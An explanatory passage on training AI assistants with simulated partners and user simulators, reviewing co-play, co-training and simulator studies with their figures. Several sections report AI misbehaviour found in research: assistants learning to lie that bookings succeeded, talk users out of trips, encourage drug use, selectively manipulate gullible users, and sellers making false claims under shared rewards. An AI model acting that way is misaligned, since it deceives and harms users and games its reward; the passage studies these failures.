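1. Train 32 agents separately, each with copies of itself, from different random starting points. Keep three versions of each: untrained, half-trained and fully trained.
2. Freeze all 96 versions and train a new agent with partners drawn from them at random.

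Partners trained from different starting points learn different conventions, and the different versions vary in skill. Because the partners are frozen, the new agent has to do all the adapting.

The test used a version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver as many soups as they can. Each of 114 people played 20 one-minute games with agents trained in various ways. Teams with a fictitious co-play agent delivered the most soups, and people preferred it to all the others. One of the other agents had trained with a program that imitated people, but that program had learned from only a few recorded games per kitchen, so the result is weak evidence about what more human data could do.

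The less-trained versions mattered most. When paired with another program that imitated people, the agent delivered 10.6 soups per game after training with the full pool, but only 4.7 after training with just the 32 fully trained partners. A pool of only twelve partners, made up of all three versions from four starting points, gave 8.4. Performance levelled off at about 32 starting points, and 128 gave 10.8.

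Strouse and colleagues' analysis of the human games suggests why. People moved much less than trained agents do, and an agent trained with expert partners has rarely encountered one who stands still. For a travel assistant, the equivalent might be simulated travellers who misread the question or lose track of what they asked for. Adding these to the pool would probably help more than adding another articulate, well-organised traveller.

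### What later tests found

The benefit of mixed skill suggests that fictitious co-play helped mostly by exposing agents to a wider range of situations, and a later experiment supports this. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents per kitchen, each only with itself, but started their games from situations that pairs of different agents had reached. In the three kitchens where separately trained agents had played badly together, their average scores rose from 96 to 198, from 138 to 193 and from 59 to 140. Unfamiliar situations had caused much of the original difficulty, and conventions had played a smaller part.

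Gessler and colleagues therefore designed kitchens that require communication. In one of them, only one cook can see which soup to make. That cook can press a button that shows the other cook the recipe, for a small penalty, or use a private signal with no penalty, such as leaving an ingredient on the counter. The cooks lose points for wrong soups.

| Training | Score with a copy of itself | Score with agents from other runs |
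|---|---|---|
| With itself | 154 | −55 |
| With itself, from varied starting situations | 156 | −17 |
| Other-play | 122 | 4 |
| Fictitious co-play | 64 | 46 |

Fictitious co-play scored highest with strangers, but its 46 points were less than a third of what an agent trained with itself earned when paired with its copy. In the other five new kitchens, fictitious co-play scored between 1 and 23 with strangers. Its pool of training partners was fairly small, and Gessler and colleagues think a larger one might do better.

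Results in Hanabi were similar. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) tested agents with simulated human partners, which were programs trained on more than 100,000 human games from one website. In the two-player game, fictitious co-play with a pool of 144 partners averaged 14.0 and other-play averaged 13.9, compared with 10.2 for an agent trained with itself. Other-play's median score was 19, well above its average, so it often coordinated well but sometimes failed completely. A third mistake ends the game with a score of 0.

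Off-belief learning, which builds up an agent's play from the literal content of hints, scored 21.0 without any human data. The test used stand-ins for human players rather than people, and the stand-ins all came from a community with its own expert conventions. Even so, off-belief learning, which limits what messages can come to mean, did much better than a method that trains the agent with many partners.

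In 2026, researchers were still looking for better kinds of variety. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe that training with more diverse partners often fails to produce reliable cooperation with new ones. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) notes that earlier work usually trained and tested each pool in a single environment, and varies the environment as well. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026), agents trained by fictitious co-play performed worse when a different procedure generated the test partners. Agents trained with the paper's own partners, which have limits on perception and movement modelled on human ones, did not get worse in the same test, but the trial with people has not yet been run.

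*PopGen* (2026) writes its partners as short programs and more often selects those the agent does badly with, so that easy partners don't dominate training. But when an assistant is learning to ask questions, a simulated traveller that misstates its own goal, as Li and colleagues' smallest simulator did, would also count as a hard partner, and the assistant would spend more of its training on replies that teach it nothing.

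The partners in a pool can also lack preferences that real people have. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is the quickest way to score, so every partner in the pool makes onion soup. When a person who dislikes onions starts on tomato soup, the fictitious co-play agent spoils that person's plan. Training partners from more random starting points wouldn't help, because they would all pursue the same reward. Similarly, if every simulated traveller wants the cheapest flight, the assistant never learns to ask whether a traveller would pay more to avoid a night connection.

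### A seller and a customer that train together

A pool can also change while the assistant trains. In IB-RL, Wang and colleagues trained separate seller and simulated-customer models at the same time. Both began by imitating about 50,000 real sales calls. Each then had its own reward and updates, and the software compared each model's rewards only with others earned in the same role.

In 70% of cases, the current seller talked to the current customer. In 20%, the seller faced an earlier version of the customer, and in 10% the customer faced an earlier version of the seller. The earlier versions did not learn. The customer also changed more slowly than the seller, with half as many updates and a tenth of the learning rate.

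GPT-5.5 played the customer in the final test, with 500 customer profiles and three calls per profile. A call succeeded if the customer agreed to further contact on WeChat. The headline figure counts profiles with at least one success in three calls. Adding the three published rates for each seller and dividing by three gives the success rate per call:

| Training of the seller (9 billion parameters) | At least one success | At least two | All three | Success per call |
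|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 62.8% | 22.2% | 4.8% | 29.9% |
| Fixed customer, fine-tuned Qwen | 78.8% | 39.6% | 10.4% | 42.9% |
| Fixed customer, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.6% | 54.4% | 19.6% | 52.9% |
| Fixed pool of three customers | 64.2% | 25.4% | 5.0% | 31.5% |
| IB-RL | 89.6% | 63.2% | 23.8% | 58.9% |

IB-RL beat training with the best fixed partner by five points on the main measure and by six points per call. More surprisingly, training with the pool of customers played by DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and a large Qwen model hardly improved on imitation.

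Wang and colleagues suggest that what the seller learned from the other two customers interfered with what worked on DeepSeek. They conclude that variety can't replace a partner that gradually changes, but one pool is weak evidence for this. The comparison includes training with DeepSeek alone but not with either of the other two alone, so those two may have been worse partners to train with. The seller also improved so little with the pool that it may have needed longer training or different settings.

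Wang and colleagues also tested giving both models the same reward. Success in at least one of three calls fell to 38.0%, compared with 62.8% from imitation alone, and the seller made false claims more often. They attribute this to "collusive conventions", patterns that raised the shared reward without making the seller better at selling. This fits the signalling game, where a shared reward favours any code that works for the pair. But the low score can't confirm the explanation, because training that damaged the seller in some other way would also lower it.

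Separate rewards were not enough by themselves. Without the earlier versions and the slower updates, the seller's reward collapsed after about 25 rounds of training, and the seller fell back on repetitive phrases. The researchers removed both measures at once, so either might have been the important one.

### Whether the fixed partner was exploited

Wang and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that training with a fixed partner leads to exploitation and that changing partners reduces it. Their other task, the negotiation over books, hats and balls from Lewis and colleagues, is a better place to check this, because the rules alone determine the score. These are the rates of agreement for the larger models:

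| Agent | With its training partner | With GLM-5.2 | With DeepSeek V4 Pro | With a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with fixed Qwen | 89.7% | 79.4% | 59.6% | 56.3% |
| Trained with fixed DeepSeek | 86.4% | 88.4% | 86.4% | 46.2% |
| IB-RL, one agent of the pair | 97.4% | 94.8% | 98.4% | 71.9% |
| IB-RL, the other agent | 97.4% | 92.9% | 92.7% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, no further training | | 84.4% | 75.3% | 75.3% |

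The agent trained with Qwen does much worse with both new models, which fits exploitation or narrow coverage. The agent trained with DeepSeek doesn't fit that explanation. It agreed slightly more often with GLM-5.2, which it had not trained with, than with its training partner, so its transfer gap on this measure is slightly negative.

The evidence that this agent is exploitative therefore depends on its games with a copy of itself, where agreement falls to 46.2%. This is a doubtful test of exploitation, because two copies of a tough negotiator may both hold out for the same item even if each would reach a deal with a more flexible partner. DeepSeek without further training, which had no training partner to exploit, also agrees less often with its own copy than with GLM-5.2.

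The same problem affects the evidence for co-adaptation. The two IB-RL agents agreed with each other 97.4% of the time and with copies of themselves 71.3% of the time on average. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to conventions within the pair, but one of the agents agreed with DeepSeek more often than with its training partner. Shared conventions should also have made the trained pair of smaller models, with 4 billion parameters, agree more often than copies did, but the pair agreed only 51.7% of the time and copies about 64%.

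During IB-RL training, the seller's success with a fixed simulated customer rose and later fell. Wang and colleagues take the fall as a sign that the seller was adapting to its changing partner instead of memorising a fixed one. The fall could also mean that the seller had become too specialised, as a similar fall with an outside partner showed in Zeng and colleagues' experiment. The good final result with GPT-5.5 is evidence against overspecialisation here, but the fall itself doesn't support the method.

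It is safer to conclude only that IB-RL did better than training with the fixed partners tested, when paired with several models it had not trained with. It is unknown whether it would also do better with people, because GPT-5.5 played every customer in the final sales test and people only read transcripts to check whether the simulated customer had consented.

Selling also differs from asking questions in that a seller and a customer want different things, so separate rewards come naturally. A traveller and a travel assistant both want the right booking, and rewarding both for it would recreate the shared reward that did so badly in the sales task. A developer could instead reward the simulated traveller only for behaving realistically, as Wang and colleagues did with the customer. The result would then depend on how well the judge's ratings reflect the behaviour of real travellers. If the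 judge rated reciting every detail on request as normal, the old exploit would remain.

### A separate trick for each partner

The calculation at the start of this section assumed that the assistant treats every traveller alike. It may be able to tell them apart. Suppose the over-helpful traveller, still one in five, always opens with "Hello! I hope you're having a great day", and the others never do. The assistant can ask that traveller generic questions and everyone else targeted ones:

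0.2 × 2.7 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.74

This is higher than the 1.5 from asking everyone targeted questions, so training favours it. A real person who opens with the same greeting then gets three generic questions, which scored only 0.3 with people in the earlier example.

If the opening doesn't reveal which kind of traveller it is, the assistant can still try a generic question and continue only if it works. That earns 2.7 with the over-helpful traveller. With the others, the failed attempt loses 0.1 and two targeted questions then earn 1.0, for a total of 0.9. The average is 0.2 × 2.7 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.26, so the test isn't worthwhile. It would be if more than a third of the pool were over-helpful. A developer can make the trick less attractive by keeping over-helpful partners rare and giving them the same range of writing styles as everyone else.

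Preventing recognition altogether would remove a useful ability. Fictitious co-play depends on agents recognising how a partner plays and adapting to it, and a good assistant should recognise that one traveller is in a hurry and another wants to discuss options.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on ratings from simulated users in four settings, including therapy and ticket booking. After each conversation, a model playing the user rated the assistant from the user's point of view. The researchers then trained the assistant towards the best-rated sixteenth of conversations and away from the worst-rated sixteenth.

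In the booking setting, the booking tool always failed. The assistant learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. In the therapy setting, it learned to encourage users to take drugs.

In a further experiment, only users whose descriptions suggested they were gullible would reward such behaviour. The others came across as independent. Even when gullible users made up 2% of users, the assistant learned to manipulate them while behaving normally with nearly everyone else. The harm to gullible users was almost the same whatever their share. Williams and colleagues suggest that their number matters more than their share, as long as the model can tell them apart. At 2%, a run of 76,800 conversations, the size of M R and colleagues' largest, would still include more than 1,500 with gullible users.

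In this set-up, the assistant could easily tell users apart because it could read a description of each user's character. The reward was also a rating, which users could give for a booking that didn't exist. Basing the reward on a check of the booking itself would have prevented that lie, but an assistant could still learn which simulated travellers recite their whole goal when asked "Anything else?"

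Filtering the training data only partly helped. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it classified as harmful. In the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to persuade users that they didn't want to travel, which the filter did not catch. Mixing in data that teaches harmless behaviour rarely helped.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely detected the change, because nothing in them marked the user as gullible. Averaging results over a pool of partners can also hide manipulation that targets only a few of them. If an assistant fails completely with 2% of its partners and does as well as before with the rest, its average reward falls by only about 2%. To find the problem, a developer has to report results separately for each kind of partner, including the rare ones.

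## Grounding the simulated user in human data and human trials

A partner pool contains only the habits that its designers thought of or that arose in training. A developer can instead build the simulated user from records of what people do. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues trained a program to imitate recorded human play in the cooking game Overcooked, then trained an agent with that program as its partner. This agent did better with people than agents trained with copies of themselves.

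Strouse and colleagues later got better results from training with a varied pool of simulated partners than with a model that imitated human players, but their imitator had little human play to learn from. Developers of chat assistants can train an imitator on hundreds of thousands of recorded conversations.

### Learning to write the user's messages

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, describe how to turn such records into a simulated user called UserLM. They took 384,336 English conversations from WildChat and had GPT-4o write a short summary of what each user wanted, without the details. They then trained a model to write each of the user's messages from the summary and the conversation so far. A conversation about Lisbon with two user messages would give three training examples:

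| What the model reads | What it learns to write |
|---|---|
| "You want to plan a weekend trip" | "Book me a trip to Lisbon for the first weekend of May" |
| The summary, the first message and the reply "What is your budget?" | "400 max" |
| All of the above and a proposed booking | A marker that ends the conversation |

The third kind of example teaches the model to leave the conversation, which prompted simulators rarely do. The researchers kept each person's conversations in the same split, so nobody appeared in both the training and test data.

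On a separate collection of conversations, UserLM's perplexity on people's messages was 7.4, while the best ordinary assistant model scored 20.8. UserLM's opening messages were also about as varied as people's, and much more varied than GPT-4o's. Training worked better when it started from a base model, which only continues text, than from a model already trained to be a helpful assistant.

GPT-4o's success as an assistant on mathematics and programming tasks was 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user, but 57.4% when UserLM did. The lower figure is consistent with the evidence that prompted simulators make tasks too easy, but a simulator that garbled the task would also lower success.

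Model-written messages are a poor substitute for real ones. Wu and Khatua, in *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, trained one simulator on 10,000 model-written replies to Reddit posts and another on about 10,000 replies from people. The reward, which measured how closely the simulator's reply resembled the reference, rose steadily on the model-written replies but barely moved on the real ones. So a simulator can look successful on invented users without getting better at imitating real ones. Real data is not enough by itself either, since this way of training on it hardly worked.

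Fine-tuning the simulated user creates a difficulty for an assistant that is learning to ask questions. Naous and colleagues kept the summaries vague because a model given a fully detailed summary just repeats it. A summary such as "plan a weekend trip" contains no budget, so the simulated traveller has to make one up when the assistant asks, and the software has no correct budget to check the booking against. Suh and colleagues avoided this problem by having judge models score the conversations. They expect their fine-tuned simulator to perform poorly with the long, detailed instructions that τ-bench gives its simulated customers.

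### An experiment that changed only the simulator

Suh and colleagues trained copies of one 3-billion-parameter assistant against different simulated users, keeping the judges, scoring guide and training method the same. All the simulated users in the main comparison came from one 14-billion-parameter model.

The simplest simulator was a prompted model that wrote every message itself. A second version began with a real person's opening message from WildChat, and a third added personas. In each conversation, the third version received either the standard instructions or instructions to be impatient, make typing errors or ask side questions the assistant couldn't answer. The fine-tuned simulator was trained on WildChat in much the same way as UserLM and also began with real opening messages.

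The researchers first tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations that the other data didn't include. The assistant wrote the next reply in each conversation, and three judge models that had played no part in training voted on whether it met each of about eleven requirements.

| Simulated user in training | Requirements met | Wins against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
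| None (untrained assistant) | 51.1% | |
| Prompted | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Prompted, real opening messages | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Prompted, real opening messages and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Fine-tuning helped most with creative writing, role play and editing, compared with the simplest prompted simulator. It made no clear difference to mathematics or programming, where the result depends more on solving the problem than on dealing with the user.

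For the human trial, 283 people wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. At each turn, a participant saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose one, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply. Each participant did this for at least five turns.

| Comparison | Share of choices won | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the prompted simulator, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
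| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against trained with the prompted one | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

Training with the prompted simulator therefore brought no gain that people could detect, although a trial of this size could miss a small one. Participants often found the drafts from the assistant trained this way complete and tidy but stiff and full of bullet points. They described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as more personal and attentive to context, but said its drafts were sometimes too long.

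The trial changed two things at once because it used the simplest prompted simulator, which also generated its own opening messages. On WildBench, the fine-tuned simulator's advantage over this version was 7.9 points, of which real opening messages account for 3.0 and personas for another 1.1. People never tried the assistants trained with the two better prompted versions, so the trial doesn't show how much of the preference came from fine-tuning. The variation between training runs is also unknown, because only one assistant of this size was trained with each simulator.

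Using a larger model helped only the fine-tuned simulator. Assistants trained with the original persona-prompted simulator met 57.7% of the requirements, compared with 57.5% and 59.2% when the simulator used newer models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Neither change is clearly more than chance. With fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the figures were 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a larger prompted model is more fluent but no more like a person, whereas a larger fine-tuned model learns more about how people write. Consistent with this, the larger fine-tuned models had lower perplexity on real messages.

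### Exploitation, narrow coverage or a flattered judge

Suh and colleagues also paired each assistant with every simulator. Subtracting the untrained assistant's score with the same partner gives these gains, in points out of 100:

| Partner in the test | Trained with prompted | Trained with prompted and personas | Trained with fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | +20.0 | +19.1 | +20.2 |
| Prompted, real opening messages | +19.6 | +23.0 | +24.2 |
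| Prompted, with personas | +16.7 | +20.7 | +21.7 |
| Fine-tuned | +12.0 | +19.4 | +21.6 |
| Fine-tuned on later conversations | +11.9 | +15.7 | +21.7 |

The assistant trained with the simplest prompted simulator scored 88.5 with that simulator and 72.9 with the fine-tuned one, a transfer gap of 15.6. The untrained assistant already had a gap of 7.6 between the same two simulators. Training added the other 8.0 by raising the score 20.0 with the prompted simulator but only 12.0 with the fine-tuned one.

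When an assistant keeps 60% of its gain with an unfamiliar partner, narrow training coverage seems a more likely explanation than exploitation. The effect of conversation length also supports this explanation. Suh and colleagues compared two assistants, one trained with real opening messages and a prompted simulator, the other with a fine-tuned simulator. When they talked to the fine-tuned simulator, both scored lower in longer conversations, but the first assistant's scores fell faster, possibly because each unfamiliar reply took it further from anything it had practised. With the prompted simulator, conversation length made little difference.

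This doesn't rule out exploitation in some of the conversations. The researchers suspect that the assistants learned behaviour specific to their simulators, but they don't identify a particular exploit or test what happens when they remove the simulator trait it relies on.

Part of the gain may also come from using the same two judges to score this table and to supply the training rewards. They gave the assistant trained with the simplest prompted simulator 12 extra points even when it talked to the fine-tuned user, yet people in the human trial liked it no better than the untrained assistant. On WildBench, with different judges, it met only 2.5 points more of the requirements. Some of the 12 points may therefore reflect features those two judges scored highly, such as complete drafts with a tidy structure. The tasks also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is a reason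 to change the judge as well as the partner in such tests.

### Prompted simulators that did transfer to people

Other studies had more success with prompted simulators. In *CollabLLM* (2025), Wu, Galley and colleagues trained an assistant with a prompted simulator and tested it on 201 people. The assistant raised their satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%.

This counts against any claim that prompted simulators don't work, because Suh and colleagues took their basic simulator's instructions, their judges' scoring guide and the design of their human trial from *CollabLLM*. However, the two studies used different starting models and training methods. *CollabLLM* scored each reply by simulating a few turns of the conversation that might follow, which gives a simulator's errors less time to build up. Nobody has tested whether that explains the different results.

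M R and colleagues trained an assistant with a prompted simulator to ask for missing details, and it also helped people. Such a simulator can evidently be good enough when the task is narrow and its rules control the trait that matters most.

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *UserRL* that real users could be easier partners than simulated ones. The researchers trained assistants on several kinds of task and tested them on two guessing games. In one, the assistant asks questions to work out what the user is thinking of, and in the other it has to uncover the hidden twist in a strange story. GPT-4o played the user in the main test, and five doctoral students in computer science replaced it in another.

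In the first game, the assistant with 4 billion parameters found 25 of 41 answers with GPT-4o and 32 with the students. The assistant with 8 billion parameters found 23 with GPT-4o and 32 with the students. In the story game, the smaller assistant scored 0.18 out of 1 with GPT-4o and 0.30 with the students.

This was because GPT-4o answered questions only with "Yes", "No" or "Maybe", while the students sometimes gave hints. One told the assistant that an event "kind of happens in the past, but not that far". The students had been told not to reveal the answer, but they treated the game as a joint effort.

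The transfer gap here is negative, but this is weak evidence about the training, because Qian and colleagues did not test the untrained assistants with the students, and a hint would help those assistants too. Five computer scientists who know they are testing a model may also be unusually patient. Still, the hints show that people can be more forthcoming than a strict simulator.

### Newer simulators, mostly without people

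*AssistanceZero*, a 2025 study, tested an assistant with people in Minecraft. The assistant had trained with a model of human builders based partly on recorded play. It inferred a person's goal from what they built and helped them, and people needed significantly fewer actions to finish their buildings. This result supports training a best response to a realistic human model. But the assistant learned from the blocks a person placed, so the trial provides no evidence about how to word a question or when to ask one.

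Two studies from October 2026 developed fine-tuned simulators further but did not test the resulting assistants with people. In *MIMESIS*, Phan and colleagues added two stages to training on human conversations. The simulator first learned from people's reports of why they had written each message and what they had thought of the assistant's reply. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for showing thirteen realistic behaviours at suitable moments, such as withholding a requirement, gradually changing the requirements and failing to cooperate with a clarifying question. If a simulated user always answers clarifying questions, training gives the assistant no incentive to learn what to do when one goes unanswered.

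Across eight types of task, agents trained with this simulator averaged 29.5 points, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5. Their advantage ranged from 1.5 to 4.6 points across the nine simulated users in the test. Three of the eight task types were new to the agents.

Phan and colleagues then gave the agent more feedback than a single reward. After each of the agent's messages, the simulator produced a private thought and a reply. Another language model, the coach, used these to write a short note on how the message could have been better. Training reinforced the words in the original message that became more probable when the agent was also given the note. This raised the average to 31.1. The private thoughts are still a model's guess at what a person would think. If they are wrong, the coach's notes give the agent more detailed training in how to please the simulator.

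In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant on ratings from the simulated user instead of a separate judge, which cut the computing needed by more than half. Before each message, the simulator writes a hidden assessment of the assistant's last reply, including a rating from 1 to 5, and the assistant's reward is the average rating. The simulator learned to write these assessments from WildChat conversations to which Gemini 3.1 Pro had added them.

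They trained an assistant with 1.5 billion parameters and tested it on WildBench, with a language model as the judge:

| Simulated user in training | Source of the reward | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | | 28.8% |
| Prompted | Separate judge | 39.8% |
| Prompted | Simulated user | 40.5% |
| Fine-tuned | Separate judge | 40.6% |
| Fine-tuned with hidden assessments | Separate judge | 41.1% |
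| Fine-tuned with hidden assessments | Simulated user | 41.4% |

Training with the prompted simulator gained 11 points, and the best alternative gained less than two points more. On the same benchmark, Suh and colleagues had found a gap of 4.9 points between a fine-tuned simulator and a prompted one with real opening messages. The simulators here were much smaller, at 4 billion parameters, which may explain part of the difference. Still, fine-tuning doesn't always bring a large advantage.

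On the *SimulatorArena* conversations, the simulator's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.38 with the human participants' own, compared with 0.24 for a prompted model of the same size. A correlation of 0.38 is still low enough that an assistant could earn high ratings that people wouldn't give. Because the same model acts as both user and judge, a single weakness can also affect both the replies and the reward.

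### Old logs and new assistants

A simulator trained on human conversations learns how people responded to the assistants available at the time. The version of WildChat that Suh and colleagues used for their main simulator contains conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. An assistant that asks more questions than those models did will create situations that are rare in the data, and the simulator will have to extrapolate how a person would react.

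*Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi et al., 2026) shows that a common way of steering simulators makes this worse. Developers often label each recorded conversation after reading all of it, for example as one with a "frustrated user", and train the simulator to write messages that fit the label. But the assistant in the recording may have caused the frustration. A simulated user given the same label will get angry with a new assistant that has done nothing wrong.

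Their calculation can be retold with the Lisbon trip. Suppose travellers accept one hotel 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, and the old assistant suggested each equally often. Half of the recorded conversations then end in a booking:

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

A developer labels each conversation by whether it ended in a booking, trains a simulator on these labels, and has it play travellers who book and those who don't in the same proportion as in the data. A new assistant always suggests the better hotel. Real travellers would accept it 80% of the time, but the simulated ones still accept it 50% of the time, because the label settles the outcome in advance. Tennenholtz and colleagues focus on testing assistants, but the same fault would be more harmful in training, because the assistant would get no reward for choosing the better hotel.

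Similarly, if the old assistant never asked about access, a label written afterwards might describe a traveller "who doesn't mention any special needs". The simulated traveller might then keep quiet about the wheelchair even when the new assistant asks.

They tested the problem with people shopping for shoes. The simulators learned from conversations with nine assistants and then talked to imitations of four others. One of these was extremely brief:

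| Customer of the brief assistant | Words per message | Messages with negative sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 11.7 | 11.9% |
| Simulator with a label from the whole conversation | 25.4 | 26.8% |
| The same, with a description of the assistant | 13.2 | 16.4% |
| Simulator that updates its state at each turn | 14.1 | 18.2% |
| The same, with a description of the assistant | 11.8 | 12.2% |

The errors also grew with the length of the conversation. Tennenholtz and colleagues measured how much the total number of words varied between customers. With the standard labels, the variance was 1.8 times the human figure in two-turn conversations and 7.2 times in those of six or more turns, an increase of about 42% per turn. With both remedies, it stayed within 7% of the human figure.

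The best remedy is hard to apply in training because the assistant changes at every step, so any fixed description of it goes out of date. A simulator that updates the simulated user's mood and aims from the conversation so far doesn't need a description of the assistant. Another option is to use only labels that were true before the conversation began, such as that the user was short of time. The goal summaries in WildChat studies also come from whole conversations, but what a person wanted probably depends less on the assistant they were talking to than how they felt at the end does.

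Even a simulator without labels can fail as the assistant moves away from the recorded conversations. Suh and colleagues warn that the assistant may steer the simulator into unfamiliar situations, where its replies become unrealistic, and then exploit those replies. Their fine-tuned simulator already tended to repeat its previous message, so the software had to detect repetitions and draw a new reply.

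They found that the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator gained 21.6 points with that simulator and 21.7 with one trained on later conversations, mostly with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini. The change from one generation of assistants to the next therefore did not visibly reduce the gain. But both sets of conversations probably contain few clarifying questions, since assistants of that period seldom asked them.

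Starting each simulation from the middle of a real conversation and continuing it for only a turn or two would keep the simulator close to real conversations. But Suh and colleagues point out that such a short simulation may end before the benefit of an earlier turn appears. For example, a question about the budget helps only once the booking is made.

### What people were asked to judge

The human trials provide less evidence about assistants' questions than their size suggests. *CollabLLM* used short writing tasks, as did Suh and colleagues. The game trials measured points or actions. Only M R and colleagues directly tested an assistant whose main job was to ask for missing details.

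The side-by-side format is particularly unsuited to testing an assistant's clarifying questions. Suppose one assistant asks who will read a blog post and the other immediately writes a draft. A participant may choose the draft because it looks like progress. The conversation then continues from the draft, so the participant never answers the question and the answer can't improve the post.

Before starting, participants in this trial had to answer a few questions about their text, such as who its audience was. Their answers were hidden details of the kind an assistant should discover. A trial could record these answers, count how many the assistant obtained and how many questions it needed, and check whether the final text used them. Suh and colleagues reported only which replies people preferred and why.

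### Human data without a simulated user

A developer who has real conversations can also train the assistant on them directly. Suh and colleagues gave the assistant the beginning of a recorded conversation, had it write the next reply and scored only that reply. The assistant trained this way met 61.0% of the WildBench requirements, almost as many as the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator (61.5%). In direct comparisons, it won 49.3% of the time. It clearly beat every assistant trained with a prompted simulator of the same size.

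Much of the benefit may therefore come from the human data rather than the simulation. However, WildBench favours this method because both score a single reply to a fixed conversation. In full conversations with the two fine-tuned simulators, the assistant trained by simulation scored 1.6 and 1.9 points higher, but people did not compare the two assistants. Scoring single replies also misses the later benefit of a question such as "What is your budget?", because the question is scored before anyone answers it.

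Training on live users would provide real answers and remove the simulator's peculiarities, but it would be expensive. Participants in the trial by Suh and colleagues took a median of 78 seconds to write a message, and the study paid $15 an hour. One of their training runs used about 300 steps of 320 conversations. If people wrote five messages in each, the work would take

300 × 320 × 5 × 78 seconds = 10,400 hours

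and cost $156,000, without counting the time they spent reading. The simulated version took about three days on eight processors. Qian and colleagues estimate that one of their runs could need about four million simulated replies.

It is also hard to use people with the usual training method, which compares several attempts at the same request. A language model can play the same traveller five times with no memory of the earlier conversations, but a person who has just been asked about wheelchair access will probably mention it in the next attempt. The developer would have to compare conversations with different people instead, and because their patience and needs differ, it would take more conversations to get an equally clear signal.

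The risks are harder to quantify. Tennenholtz and colleagues warn that even testing an unproven assistant on live users can harm them and damage a company's reputation. Reinforcement learning adds to the risk because the assistant has to try bad actions to discover that they are bad. Real travellers' requests also have no answer key, so the reward would often have to be the traveller's own rating. A traveller who doesn't yet know that a booking failed could then reward the assistant for saying it had succeeded, as Williams and colleagues' simulated users did.

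One compromise, proposed by Suh and colleagues, is to train the assistant with a simulator for a while, collect new conversations between people and the improved assistant, use them to update the simulator, and repeat. At the rate above, 1,000 new conversations would cost about $1,600 in writing time, so ten rounds would cost a tenth as much as a full training run with people. The new conversations would include people's responses to the assistant's current questions, which the old logs lack. It is unknown whether 1,000 would be enough to correct a simulator that had learned from almost 270,000 older ones.
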